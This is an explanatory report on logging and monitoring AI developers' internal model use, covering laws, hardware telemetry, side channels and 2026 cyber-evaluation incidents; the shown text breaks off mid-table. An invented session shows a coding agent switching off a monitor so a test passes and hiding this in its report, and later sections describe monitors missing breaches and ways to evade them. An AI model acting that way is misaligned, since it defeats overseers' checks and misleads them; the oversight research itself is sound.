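# Metadata and content logs of AI developers' internal model use: what each can prove and what each costs

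## What a developer's systems record when its own staff and agents use a model

Companies that develop large AI models also use them heavily. Their engineers write software with the newest model, their researchers have it run experiments, and automated jobs call it day and night. Internal use means use of a model by the company that developed it, including by its staff, contractors, automated jobs and AI agents. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task by itself, running commands and changing files.

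Internal use often starts well before the public hears of a model. Anthropic gave its staff a first version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. Before opening access, the company held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour because it was worried about damage to its own infrastructure. It had not done this for any earlier model. Anthropic disclosed these details in the system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for longer, roughly six months before release, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, cites an estimate from the evaluation group METR that in early 2026 the best internal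 models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a released model produces signals its developer does not control, such as problem reports from users, tests by researchers, and scrutiny from journalists and competitors. A model that stays inside the company produces none of these, so regulators cannot find out for themselves which systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. The internal set-up also differs from the one customers use. Staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and some can rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. Customers reach a model through a metered and logged interface, partly because they pay by usage. Staff use may not be billed, in which case there is no billing log of it.

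Anyone checking a rule on internal use therefore has to work from records that the developer's own systems write. A metadata record shows who or what started a query or job, when it ran, which model version and hardware it used, and how large it was, but not its content. A content record holds the prompts, outputs, written reasoning, and tool calls with their results. A transcript is the full content record of one session or run, in order. An action record comes from the system that an agent affected and shows what the agent did there, such as changing a file, opening a network connection or deleting a job. It may hold only metadata or include content too. A derived record is a label, score or summary that a person or system produces from content and keeps with it or in its place.

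### The path of one request

Developers publish little about their internal systems. The path described here is typical of a large software company, and developers' actual systems will differ in detail.

Suppose an employee wants a coding agent to repair a failing test. She signs in through the company's single sign-on service, which checks her password and a second factor and issues a short-lived credential. The service can log the account, time, device, network address and whether the attempt succeeded, but it never handles her request to the agent. If the agent then uses her credential, every later system will record her as the actor, and an investigator will struggle to separate what she typed from what the agent did. Giving the agent its own identity, tied to the person who started it, avoids this problem.

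The agent program runs on the employee's laptop or on a remote machine. Before each call to the model, it assembles a long text: the system prompt (standing instructions that set the agent's role and limits), her request, descriptions of the available tools, and any files the agent has read so far. Many agent programs save the transcript to a local file as it grows. This creates a content record with almost no effort, but the employee, and often the agent, can alter it.

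The assembled text goes to a gateway, a server that checks the credential, applies usage limits and routes the request to one of the company's models. The gateway is the natural place to keep a metadata log, which can record a request number, the caller, the time, the model version, any error, and the number of tokens in and out. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about four characters of English. The gateway normally decrypts the request to route it, so it can also save the full text of requests and responses, and switching from a metadata log to a content log may take only a change to one setting on that server.

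Behind the gateway, a model server runs the model on accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The server can log the exact set of weights in use, the text-generation settings, the machine and the processing time. Model servers usually batch many requests together, so a hardware log shows the load on a chip but not one employee's share of it. The model server is also where the written reasoning that many models produce before an answer first appears. Some set-ups shorten or remove this reasoning before sending the answer on, and in those only the model server can keep the full version.

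A model can edit a file only by writing a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a command to run. The agent program runs the command and returns the result to the model in a new request, so a half-hour session can consist of dozens of requests, each repeating much of the conversation so far. For each tool call, the agent program can keep the tool's name and running time, which are metadata, or the command and its full result, which are content.

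The tools then act on other systems, which write action records. A code repository stores who changed which lines. An operating system can log every program that starts, and a network proxy can log every connection with its destination and size. Action records can also show effects that the transcript misses. When an agent runs a script, the transcript holds the command that started the script and whatever the script printed. If the script also deleted forty files without printing anything, only the file system's log can show it. Action records lack the request and the reasoning, so an investigator usually has to join them to a transcript, which requires a shared session number or at least well-synchronised clocks.

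Agents also start other agents. Kwon and Casper describe internal set-ups in which one system decides which others to invoke, with little human oversight. Unless each session's record includes the number of the session that launched it, the log will appear to show many unrelated sessions under the same account.

### Jobs that bypass the gateway

Much internal use does not pass through the gateway. Training and evaluation jobs run on clusters of accelerators, where a program called a scheduler allocates chips to waiting jobs. A researcher or agent submits a script and requests, for example, 64 accelerators for six hours. The scheduler can log the account, the project, the submission, start and end times, the machines it assigned and whether the job finished normally. Some schedulers can also keep the script, which counts as content. At launch, the job can record its code version, the model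 checkpoint it loaded (a saved state of the weights) and the location of its data. While it runs, an experiment-tracking tool can collect figures such as test scores, and the job writes output files to the locations its author specified.

An evaluation job commonly loads the model's weights onto its own chips and asks the model thousands of questions. Reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success, generates even more model text, and the model may run tools along the way. The gateway's log may contain none of these exchanges. The scheduler's entry has only a few fields, which show, for example, that a particular account held a particular set of 64 chips for six hours. That entry alone doesn't show whether the job trained a model, tested one or used one for some other task. Prompts and outputs survive only if the job's own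 code saves them, and a researcher who needs only the scores has little reason to save the rest.

This matters for coverage, the share of all internal use that a given log or monitor captures. A company could log every staff conversation at the gateway and still miss most of the text its models produce. A rule that mentions only "queries" makes this gap likely, so the drafter has to name jobs as well.

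### One session, recorded twice

In this invented example, an employee asks a coding agent to find out why a nightly evaluation keeps failing and to fix it. A metadata record of the session might look like this.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Session | 20931, no parent session |
| Started by | Employee 4471, through agent identity 4471-02 |
| Login | Single sign-on, 14:01:50, company laptop |
| Start and end | 3 March, 14:02:11 to 14:31:40 |
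| Model version | Internal checkpoint 0217, standard safeguards |
| System prompt | Version 38 |
| Model requests | 14, no errors |
| Tokens | 412,000 in, 9,300 out |
| Tool calls | 13: six file reads, four shell commands, two file edits, one job submission |
| Job started | 88214, eight accelerators, 14:14:20 to 14:29:20 (two accelerator-hours) |
| Network | Three internal hosts, no outside connections |

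The content record of the same half hour begins with the text of system prompt 38, which forbids the agent to change monitoring settings without a second person's approval. The employee then writes that the evaluation has failed three nights in a row and asks the agent to fix and rerun it. The agent reads the configuration and the error log and finds that a file path contains a typo and that the run stops whenever a monitoring process takes longer than 30 seconds to respond. In its written reasoning, the agent considers a longer time limit, then notes that the run would pass sooner with the monitor off. It corrects the path, switches the monitor off and submits the job, which passes. In its closing message, the agent tells the employee that a bad path and a timeout had caused the failures and that the evaluation now works, but does not mention the monitor.

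If the model had lengthened the time limit instead, the metadata record would have been the same apart from small differences in token counts and times. The repository's action record shows more than the metadata but less than the transcript. If it keeps the changed lines, a reviewer can see that the monitor was switched from on to off without opening the transcript. A reviewer who has only the file name and the time sees an edit to a configuration file, which is expected in a session meant to repair a configuration.

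Some items are not clearly metadata or content. If a rule uses those terms but doesn't assign these items to either category, whoever builds the log decides where they go. The table gives a workable classification.

| Item | Placement | Reason and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Content | It is text that the model reads. A version number is metadata, provided the company keeps the text of every version somewhere. |
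| Tool names | Metadata | They come from a fixed list, such as "file edit". The arguments are content. |
| File names | Content by default | People choose them freely, and a name can give away a project. A repository number can stand in for them in a metadata record. |
| Written reasoning | Content | This holds even where no user ever sees it. A summary of it is a derived record. |
| Classifier scores | Derived record | A program computes them from content. Once the content is gone, nobody can recompute or check them. |
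| Network addresses | Metadata | A host name and a byte count describe a connection. The rest of a web address may contain search terms or data, and is content. |

System prompt version numbers and written reasoning need more care in internal use than elsewhere. Some staff can rewrite the system prompt, so a version number is enough only if the system automatically assigns a new one at every change. Written reasoning is evidence of what the model wrote, which may not be everything that drove its behaviour. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic says it found oversights late in its evaluations that had put it at risk of overestimating how reliably such reasoning can be monitored.

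### Recording, keeping, reading and disclosing

Arguments about logging tend to conflate four separate decisions: what the developer records, how long it keeps the record, who or what reads it, and who outside the company may see it. A company might record every transcript and delete it the next day, keep transcripts for years without anyone opening them, or have software read all of them and let people see only the few it flags.

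A duty to record is of little use without a retention period, the time a company keeps a record before deleting it. Without one, a developer could meet a duty to "log all agent sessions" while overwriting the logs every 24 hours. The period can vary by type of record, so a company might keep metadata for years and transcripts for weeks. If it keeps derived records, such as a classifier's verdicts, longer than the transcripts they came from, an investigator will have the classifier's judgement but no transcripts to check it against.

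Much of the worry about content logs is that a manager or security officer will read a colleague's prompts. In offline monitoring, a program reviews transcripts after the actions in them have taken place, before any person reads them, and often no person ever does. The transcripts must be stored at least until that program has run. A rule can allow automated review of every transcript and still require a stated reason, and an entry in a second log, whenever a person opens one. The limits that employment and privacy law place on such reading vary by country and by kind of record.

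A developer might give a regulator a summary, a count, a sample of records, or supervised access on its premises. Other industries give regulators more access than AI does at present. Kwon and Casper contrast the American nuclear regulator, whose inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data, with AI rules under which disclosure is mostly voluntary. A developer can keep full transcripts and send a regulator only the results of checks on them, though the regulator then needs some reason to trust the checks.

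### What the law asks for

The two American state laws on advanced models both cover internal use, but neither specifies which fields a log of that use should contain or how long a developer should keep it.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also requires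 a public report when a developer "deploys" a model, defined as making it available to a third party, so internal use alone does not trigger a report.

The only retention period in these provisions covers published documents, not the logs behind them. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer that redacts parts of a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years.

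SB 53 creates some indirect pressure to log. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a promise in the framework to record and monitor agent sessions becomes enforceable. But Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a developer can avoid this liability by leaving logging out of it. The incident reporting rule has a similar weakness, because the 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident starts only when the developer discovers it, and a developer with poor records may discover it late or never.

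New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows the Californian text. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the earlier article and substitutes a new one, so descriptions of the law from before the amendment are unreliable. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's, it requires developers to address internal use in a framework, and it has the same quarterly summaries and five-year rule for redacted information. Unlike California's, it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

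New York also leaves more room for a future logging rule. The responsible office in the Department of Financial Services may make regulations to implement the article and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. A rule requiring developers to keep particular log fields is not clearly a reporting requirement, so the office would probably have to rely on its general power to make regulations. The state is also building the staff to enforce the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration of large developers has opened and that the attorney general announced a dedicated unit on 17 November. Still, as Kwon and Casper object, regulators in both states receive summaries rather than the underlying data, and neither law gives them an independent means of verification.

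Pistillo treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act applies to internal use at all. The Act covers providers that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supply "for own use in the Union". On this reading, the Act covers a coding agent that a developer offers to staff in its Dublin office. But the Act excludes systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. General-purpose models raise a further question because their obligations under the Act depend on being "placed on the market". Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, but exempts purely internal processes that are not essential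 to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo concludes that the Act could apply to internal use unless the sole purpose is scientific research. That argument is strong for an agent that European staff use every day and much weaker for an experimental checkpoint that only researchers in California test.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which explains how signatories can comply with the Act, comes closer to the subject but does not cover logs. Under Measure 7.1, signatories agree to describe to the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Under Appendix 4.4, they agree to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by a model or a model copying itself out of the company. Doing either well would be hard without records, but the developer decides which fields any log contains.

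Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically (Article 12), and providers and deployers must keep the resulting logs for at least six months where they control them (Articles 19 and 26). High-risk status depends mainly on a system's purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and evaluating workers' performance, but not coding or AI research. A developer that used its own model to screen applicants for a European office could therefore have to keep logs of that use, but not of its far more powerful research agents. The Act specifies minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A compliance team should therefore check the date in the current consolidated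 text.

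## Which rules metadata can test and which need content

No current law specifies the fields of an internal-use log, so whoever drafts a rule also has to decide which records will test it. A workable procedure is to write the rule in one sentence, write down what would show a breach and what would show compliance, and then pick the least revealing record that settles each. The two need separate answers because a record that exposes a breach often can't prove compliance.

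Metadata can test the rule that only cleared staff may query model X, without anyone reading a prompt. One gateway entry from an account that was not on the cleared list that day shows a breach. To show compliance, the developer needs an entry for every query, the scheduler's entry for every job that loaded the model's weights directly, and a dated copy of the list.

### Six sample rules

The table applies the procedure to that rule and five others, some of which resemble current proposals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to cap the compute that developers use for capabilities research and to require a delay before they use a new model for AI research. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report how much compute they use for experiments that AI designed and coded, how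 much AI-written code enters production without human review, and how many people can access model versions with reduced safety filters.

| Rule | What shows a breach | What shows compliance | Least revealing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cleared staff may query model X | One query from an account not on the list at the time | Every query and every job that loaded the model, matched to the list | Metadata |
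| No internal use before sign-off | One query or job dated before the sign-off | The full usage history of that version and its earlier checkpoints | Metadata, plus a purpose label if the rule exempts safety testing |
| A cap on compute for experiments run by AI | A total above the cap | The hours of every job, each assigned to a person or an AI | Metadata if "run by AI" means "submitted by an agent"; content if it means "designed by AI" |
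| No weapons-related use of a version without safety filters outside the red team (staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses) | One prompt or output on the subject from outside the team | No use at all outside the team, or a review of every outside session | Metadata if outside use is zero; otherwise the content of the outside sessions |
| Human review of AI-written code before merging | One merge of such code without an earlier human approval | An approval for every such merge, and evidence that the reviewer understood the code | Repository metadata for the approval; questions to the reviewer for the understanding |
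| Accurate periodic reports on how models are used | One figure that the logs contradict | A recalculation of every figure from complete records | Metadata for counts; content for kinds of task |

The wording of a rule can change which records an auditor needs to test it. Safety testing before sign-off, such as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, is a use of the model, so a rule that exempts testing requires a label on each job. If the submitter writes the label, an auditor has to check some labels against the job scripts, which are content.

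The compute cap has a similar problem. In the invented session 20931, an employee asked for a rerun and the agent submitted a job that used two accelerator-hours. Those hours count if the cap covers jobs that agents submit. If the cap covers experiments that AI designed, we can't tell from the log whether they count, because it doesn't record who designed the evaluation. The first definition is easy to check but easy to get around, since staff can submit agent-written scripts under their own names.

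Metadata alone can test the weapons rule if the gateway and scheduler logs show that nobody outside the red team used the unfiltered version. If other researchers need that version, for instance to build safety classifiers, a person or an automated system has to review their sessions.

For the merging rule, the repository shows who approved a change and when, but an approval can be a single click, so it doesn't prove that anyone read the code. Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while review comments per line had fallen. Comments were far rarer on code from automated accounts. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, who must answer without AI help. These audits produce evidence that no usage log contains. The developer also has to know which code AI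 wrote, and Bodkin and colleagues note that AI use on a programmer's own machine is hard to track without volunteers, close monitoring or detection software. A drafter can avoid that problem by requiring human review of every merge.

Periodic reports draw on both metadata and content. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists disclosures a developer could make. Metadata can supply the number of people with access and the share of internal computing that goes to internal models. It can also show how long agents run without human steering, provided the log marks which messages came from a person. Reporting the kinds of task that models perform requires content, or labels that a classifier derived from it.

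Anthropic's own figures show how much can depend on such labels. Bodkin and colleagues report the company's statement that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Message counts could show how often a person stepped in, but a checker would have to read the messages to judge whether the person was supervising or doing the main part of the work.

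Written policies are weak evidence that a developer follows any of these rules. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give the example of the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known software flaws unpatched until attackers exploited them in 2017. They recommend audits of working systems, including tests of whether logging captures the relevant interactions.

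### Why compliance is harder to prove than a breach

Most of these rules prohibit something outright. One record can show that a developer broke such a rule, but clean records can't prove compliance unless the log is complete. If a developer has logged 99% of its sessions with model X and all of them comply, we still can't be 99% certain that the rule was followed, because anyone who meant to break it would have looked for a way to do it in the unlogged 1%. Proving that no entries are missing requires evidence from outside the log, such as a comparison with hardware hours.

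Testing a rule about content requires a reliable way to read the records, as well as the records themselves. Deciding whether a transcript shows weapons-related use takes judgement, unlike checking a caller against a list, which gives the same answer every time. If ten sessions in a year break the rule and the reviewing software catches 80% of such sessions, it will miss two on average, even with a perfect log. A developer that reports no breaches should therefore also report how often its reviewing software finds breaches that testers plant.

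A missing record can hide a breach of a ban, such as a ban on uncleared queries, but it looks like a breach of a duty, such as a duty to have a human approve every merge. A duty therefore gives the developer a reason to keep its records in order, and drafters can use this by rewriting bans as duties. For example, the access rule could require every query to carry a valid clearance number and treat any unexplained hour of accelerator time as a breach in itself.

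Some engineers hope that hardware will eventually prove directly that certain operations did not take place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design that would do this by accounting for all of a chip's computation. The broader framework behind the design, a family of tamper-resistant chip add-ons called FlexHEG, is still at an early design stage.

Even a single incriminating record needs checking before anyone makes an accusation. A wrong clock can make a query appear to predate the sign-off, and a shared account can make a cleared colleague look like an intruder. Comparing the record with one from another system, such as the login service, usually resolves these doubts.

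### What hardware measurements reveal about a job

A scheduler entry often doesn't show what a job did, so researchers have tried to work it out from chip measurements. An early resource was *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), a labelled set of processor and memory readings from ten types of neural network. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that cloud companies can already roughly classify jobs from their billing data. It also reports that classifiers trained on detailed readings reached 95% accuracy across ten model types, but cautions that this may not hold for the largest AI jobs in a working data centre.

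*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine counters built into Nvidia chips, read once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic to and from the chip. Its dataset covers nine chip models and 1,404 runs: 867 of training, 352 of inference (running a finished model to get outputs) and 185 of other work, such as physics simulation and cryptocurrency mining. A random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, labelled 30-second stretches as training or not training. It was right 98.2% of the time, detecting 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else. It did much worse on some training runs that the researchers had disguised in ways that were missing from its own training data.

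These results hold only if the counter readings are genuine. The chip operator controls the software that reads the counters, so a developer could forge readings or replay old ones to mislead an inspector. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) therefore used an external measurement, from a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Training was distinguishable mainly by the step in which the chip updates the model's weights. The method has worked on one chip so far, and an inspector would need physical access to install the probe.

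Both studies establish what type of computation a chip is doing. Developers routinely train models, so this matters only where a rule depends on it, such as a cap on training compute or a promise that a cluster runs inference only. The type of computation doesn't show who designed an experiment or what anyone wanted from it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as unsolved whether hardware data could show that an inference job involved malicious cyber activity, and neither of these later studies attempts to show this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that training and inference could become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge.

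### What a small error rate means when breaches are rare

Even with a false-positive rate of 3.06%, most flags can be false if breaches are rare. Suppose a developer has promised to use one cluster only for inference, and in a month the cluster runs 100,000 jobs, ten of which are forbidden training runs. If Rahman and Tajdari's rates held for whole jobs, the classifier would catch 9.9 of the ten on average. It would also flag about 3,060 of the 99,990 permitted jobs, so about one flag in 310 would be a real breach.

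The general formula is

share of flags that are real = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)),

where b is the share of jobs that break the rule, r is the share of breaches that the classifier catches, and f is the share of permitted jobs that it wrongly flags. In the study, 97.4% of flags were correct, because more than half of the runs really were training. In the example b is one in 10,000. For half the flags to be real, f would have to fall to about one in 10,000 as well, roughly 300 times lower than the published rate.

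The problem is worse for longer jobs. A six-hour job contains 720 stretches of 30 seconds, and at an error rate of 3.06% the classifier would wrongly flag about 22 of them. A monitor therefore needs a rule for combining the results from these stretches, such as flagging a job only when most of them look like training. The developer has to measure that rule's error rate separately.

A flag of this kind is a reason to look further, usually by opening the job's script or output, if the developer has kept it. A flag from a lookup rule, such as one that checks the gateway log for uncleared accounts, is wrong only if the records are faulty.

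### What packet sizes reveal about a conversation

A Microsoft study provides evidence that metadata can expose content. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether someone who can watch encrypted traffic but not decrypt it could tell what a person was discussing with a chatbot. Standard web encryption hides the words of a message but not its length, since the encrypted version is as long as the original plus a constant. Chatbots send their answers piece by piece as they generate them, so an observer sees a sequence of packet sizes and times between packets that varies with the answer.

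McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of a target question about the legality of money laundering. They put each version to 28 commercial models 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings and tested them on phrasings of the target question left out of training. They scored the classifiers on a measure that combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of target conversations found), where 100% is perfect. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models and 71% for the most resistant one.

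They also projected the attack's precision if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% when the attacker tried to find a fifth of the target conversations. When the attacker tried to find half, it stayed at 100% for eight models and fell to 10.5% or less for the other nine.

McDonald and Bar Or caution that these figures extrapolate from a much smaller test, and simple arithmetic shows how much that matters. At 50% recall, a single false alarm among roughly 2,300 unrelated questions would produce a precision of 10.5%. If 100% precision means no false alarms in a test of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.13% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who found a fifth of the target conversations would be right about less than 2% of the conversations they flagged. The experiment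 shows clearly that packet patterns carry information about a topic, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could pick out one conversation in 10,000.

Random padding, sending several tokens together and injecting fake packets were only partial defences. Each lowered the score by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points in the main tests. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their services.

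Whisper Leak used the size and timing of each packet in sequence, whereas the metadata record of session 20931 holds only totals. A log that stores the size and time of every streamed piece reveals much more than one that stores a token count, so the drafter of a logging rule should treat it more like a content record. Whisper Leak's method has little to offer as a compliance tool, because a developer can already read the text at its own gateway, and a classifier trained on single questions about one topic would be poor evidence about a long agent session.

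### What content cannot settle

Compliance with a rule about purpose depends on what someone intended. Even a full transcript may not show this, because a person can split the work across many sessions. Someone who wanted to run a forbidden experiment could have one session write the data loader, another the training loop and a third the scoring script. Each session would look routine to a human or automated reviewer who read only that one. The sessions may be linked only by metadata, such as a shared account or project, and even that link could be missing if the person used several accounts.

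Other requests are ambiguous from their text alone. "Find a way past this login page" is a normal request from a security tester and a serious matter from almost anyone else. The reviewer needs the person's role and the approval for the test, which are in other systems. Agents' actions can be just as unclear. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that an apparently subversive action may come from vague instructions or limited ability, and that a model's written reasoning may be misleading or a justification after the fact.

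The transcript also ends when the model returns its answer. If an employee then copies a design into a private document or reads it out in a meeting, the content log does not record it. Action records may show the copying, but not the reading aloud.

Borrowed credentials and sub-agents can make it unclear who acted. A command may come from a program that the employee never addressed and didn't know was running. Bodkin and colleagues describe single pieces of research that may consist of hundreds of simultaneous agent runs, and they hold whoever directed the work and accepted the results accountable for all of it. That is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't show that the person knew what any one run did. If a rule punishes only knowing misuse, the investigator needs other evidence, such as interviews, to establish what the person had seen.

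### Is metadata enough?

Supporters of metadata-only logging can point out that drafters can write rules that metadata can test. Instead of banning weapons-related use of an unfiltered model, a rule can ban all use outside the red team, which an investigator can check by looking up who used the model. Rahman and Tajdari similarly argue that an inspector can learn whether a chip is training a model without seeing the weights, data or code. If the metadata shows something odd, an investigator can then ask for content.

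That last step works only if the content still exists and the metadata looks odd. Session 20931, in which the agent switched off a monitor, would have gone unnoticed. Broad access rules block harmless work and do nothing to check the people they let in.

One reason to log content is that an agent with a permitted user, an approved model and valid access can still sabotage an experiment without breaking any rule that metadata can test. Chan and colleagues also note that AI systems leave extensive logs and written reasoning, which make their work easier to audit than the same work done by a person.

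One reply is that reviewers can catch much of this from action records, such as the changed line in the repository, with less exposure. Another is that a transcript helps only if its reader can recognise the problem.

Supporters of metadata have the better argument on rules about access and timing, because content would expose more information without changing the verdict. Their argument fails for rules about conduct. Action records help detect some breaches of these rules, but others, such as a false statement in an agent's closing message, appear only in the transcript, and a company that never recorded the transcript cannot produce it later.

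### Measures of AI-driven research as a test case

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects human oversight. Developers would get nine of them from controlled tests, staff surveys, personnel files and accounts, without logs of everyday internal use. The other five depend on records of daily work, or need such records as a check.

| Measure | What metadata gives | What needs content or another record | Sensitivity, as Chan and colleagues rate it |
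|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Hours in each program | What is on the screen, to tell reviewing AI output from writing code | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Approvals, and dates when staff found defects | The work itself, and which parts AI wrote | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Time, model version and task number | The attempted action, its context and the likely reason for it | Moderate to high |
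| How compute divides among activities | Chip-hours by job and project | Job scripts or chat logs, where the project name doesn't settle the activity | High |
| What AI systems have permission to do | The permission settings | Action records, to compare the settings with practice | Moderate to high |

The defects measure requires the most information from a log. A developer has to know which outputs AI produced, what kind of review each one had, what defects it contained and when someone noticed them. Chan and colleagues rate the measure's feasibility as low to moderate, partly because people and AI often write the same file together. They point to a proposed standard from the software company Cursor for labelling AI-generated code, which would record authorship as metadata. But even people who have read all of a scientific analysis can disagree about whether it contains a defect.

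Content also has limits, as the count of subversion attempts shows. For each incident, Chan and colleagues would have developers record the date, the model version, what the system tried to do, how they detected it, and whether it seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. All but the first two require someone to interpret a transcript or an action record. An AI system may try to avoid detection, so the true number could be well above the recorded one. A rising count might mean worse behaviour or better detection, and a regulator can't tell which without knowing how much of the company's use the monitor covered.

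Any company that runs agents has already had to decide what they may do, so permission lists seem the easiest case. But Chan and colleagues warn that the written permissions may not match practice, because managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without much thought. Action records can expose the exceptions. The time between a request and its approval is a rough sign of careless approval, since a reviewer who approves 400 changed lines in nine seconds has not read them.

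Metadata can reveal as much as content, or more. The compute measure can come largely from scheduler entries, yet it is the only one of the five measures that Chan and colleagues rate as highly sensitive, because it would show competitors how large a company's resources are and how productive its research is. Sorting the jobs may also require content. Chan and colleagues suggest that one classifier could label jobs on the cluster and another could label agent and chat logs, and both sets of labels would be derived records.

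Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that independent organisations corroborate the results or collect some of the data under a standard method. These organisations could check a figure built from metadata by repeating the calculation from the raw entries. To check a figure built from content, they would also have to read some of the transcripts and decide whether they agreed with the labels.

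## What the incident reviews of 2026 showed about each kind of record

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several serious failures in their own internal use of models. Four of these cases show which records investigators had and what investigators could and could not establish from them.

### Case 1: Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it tests how well the model can break into computers. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a piece of secret text on another machine in a fictional company's network. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. But a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, had left access open, and in a few runs Claude attacked real organisations.

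Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found the incidents by searching its own transcripts. It began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the incidents involved six of them.

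In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

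The July search was incomplete because the AI agents used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which is carrying out an independent review. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This attack happened three months before the oldest one the company had known about, and it went unnoticed for about seven months.

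Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, sub-agent logs and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Staff would probably have discovered the problem much sooner if someone had been monitoring a log of network connections. The environments were supposed to be sealed, with connections allowed only to a short list of approved hosts. A program can check for violations of that rule without reading any of the transcript. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an alert at the first outside connection could have reached staff while a run was still going. The run that scanned 9,000 targets would have been easy to detect this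 way.

Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem earlier, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. But Irregular had built the environment that contained the open connection, so some of the network logs may have been Irregular's. A logging duty that covers only the developer's own systems could miss them.

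The scan of 481 million transcripts also shows the value of a connection log, because the scan's first stage tried to infer from text the connections that such a log records directly. Text is a poor substitute because transcripts contain many addresses that no program contacted, which may account for a large part of the 9.2 million flags. Transcripts can also miss connections that a script opens without printing the address.

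Once an investigator knows that a run reached the internet, the connection log has much less to offer.

| Question | Connection log | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
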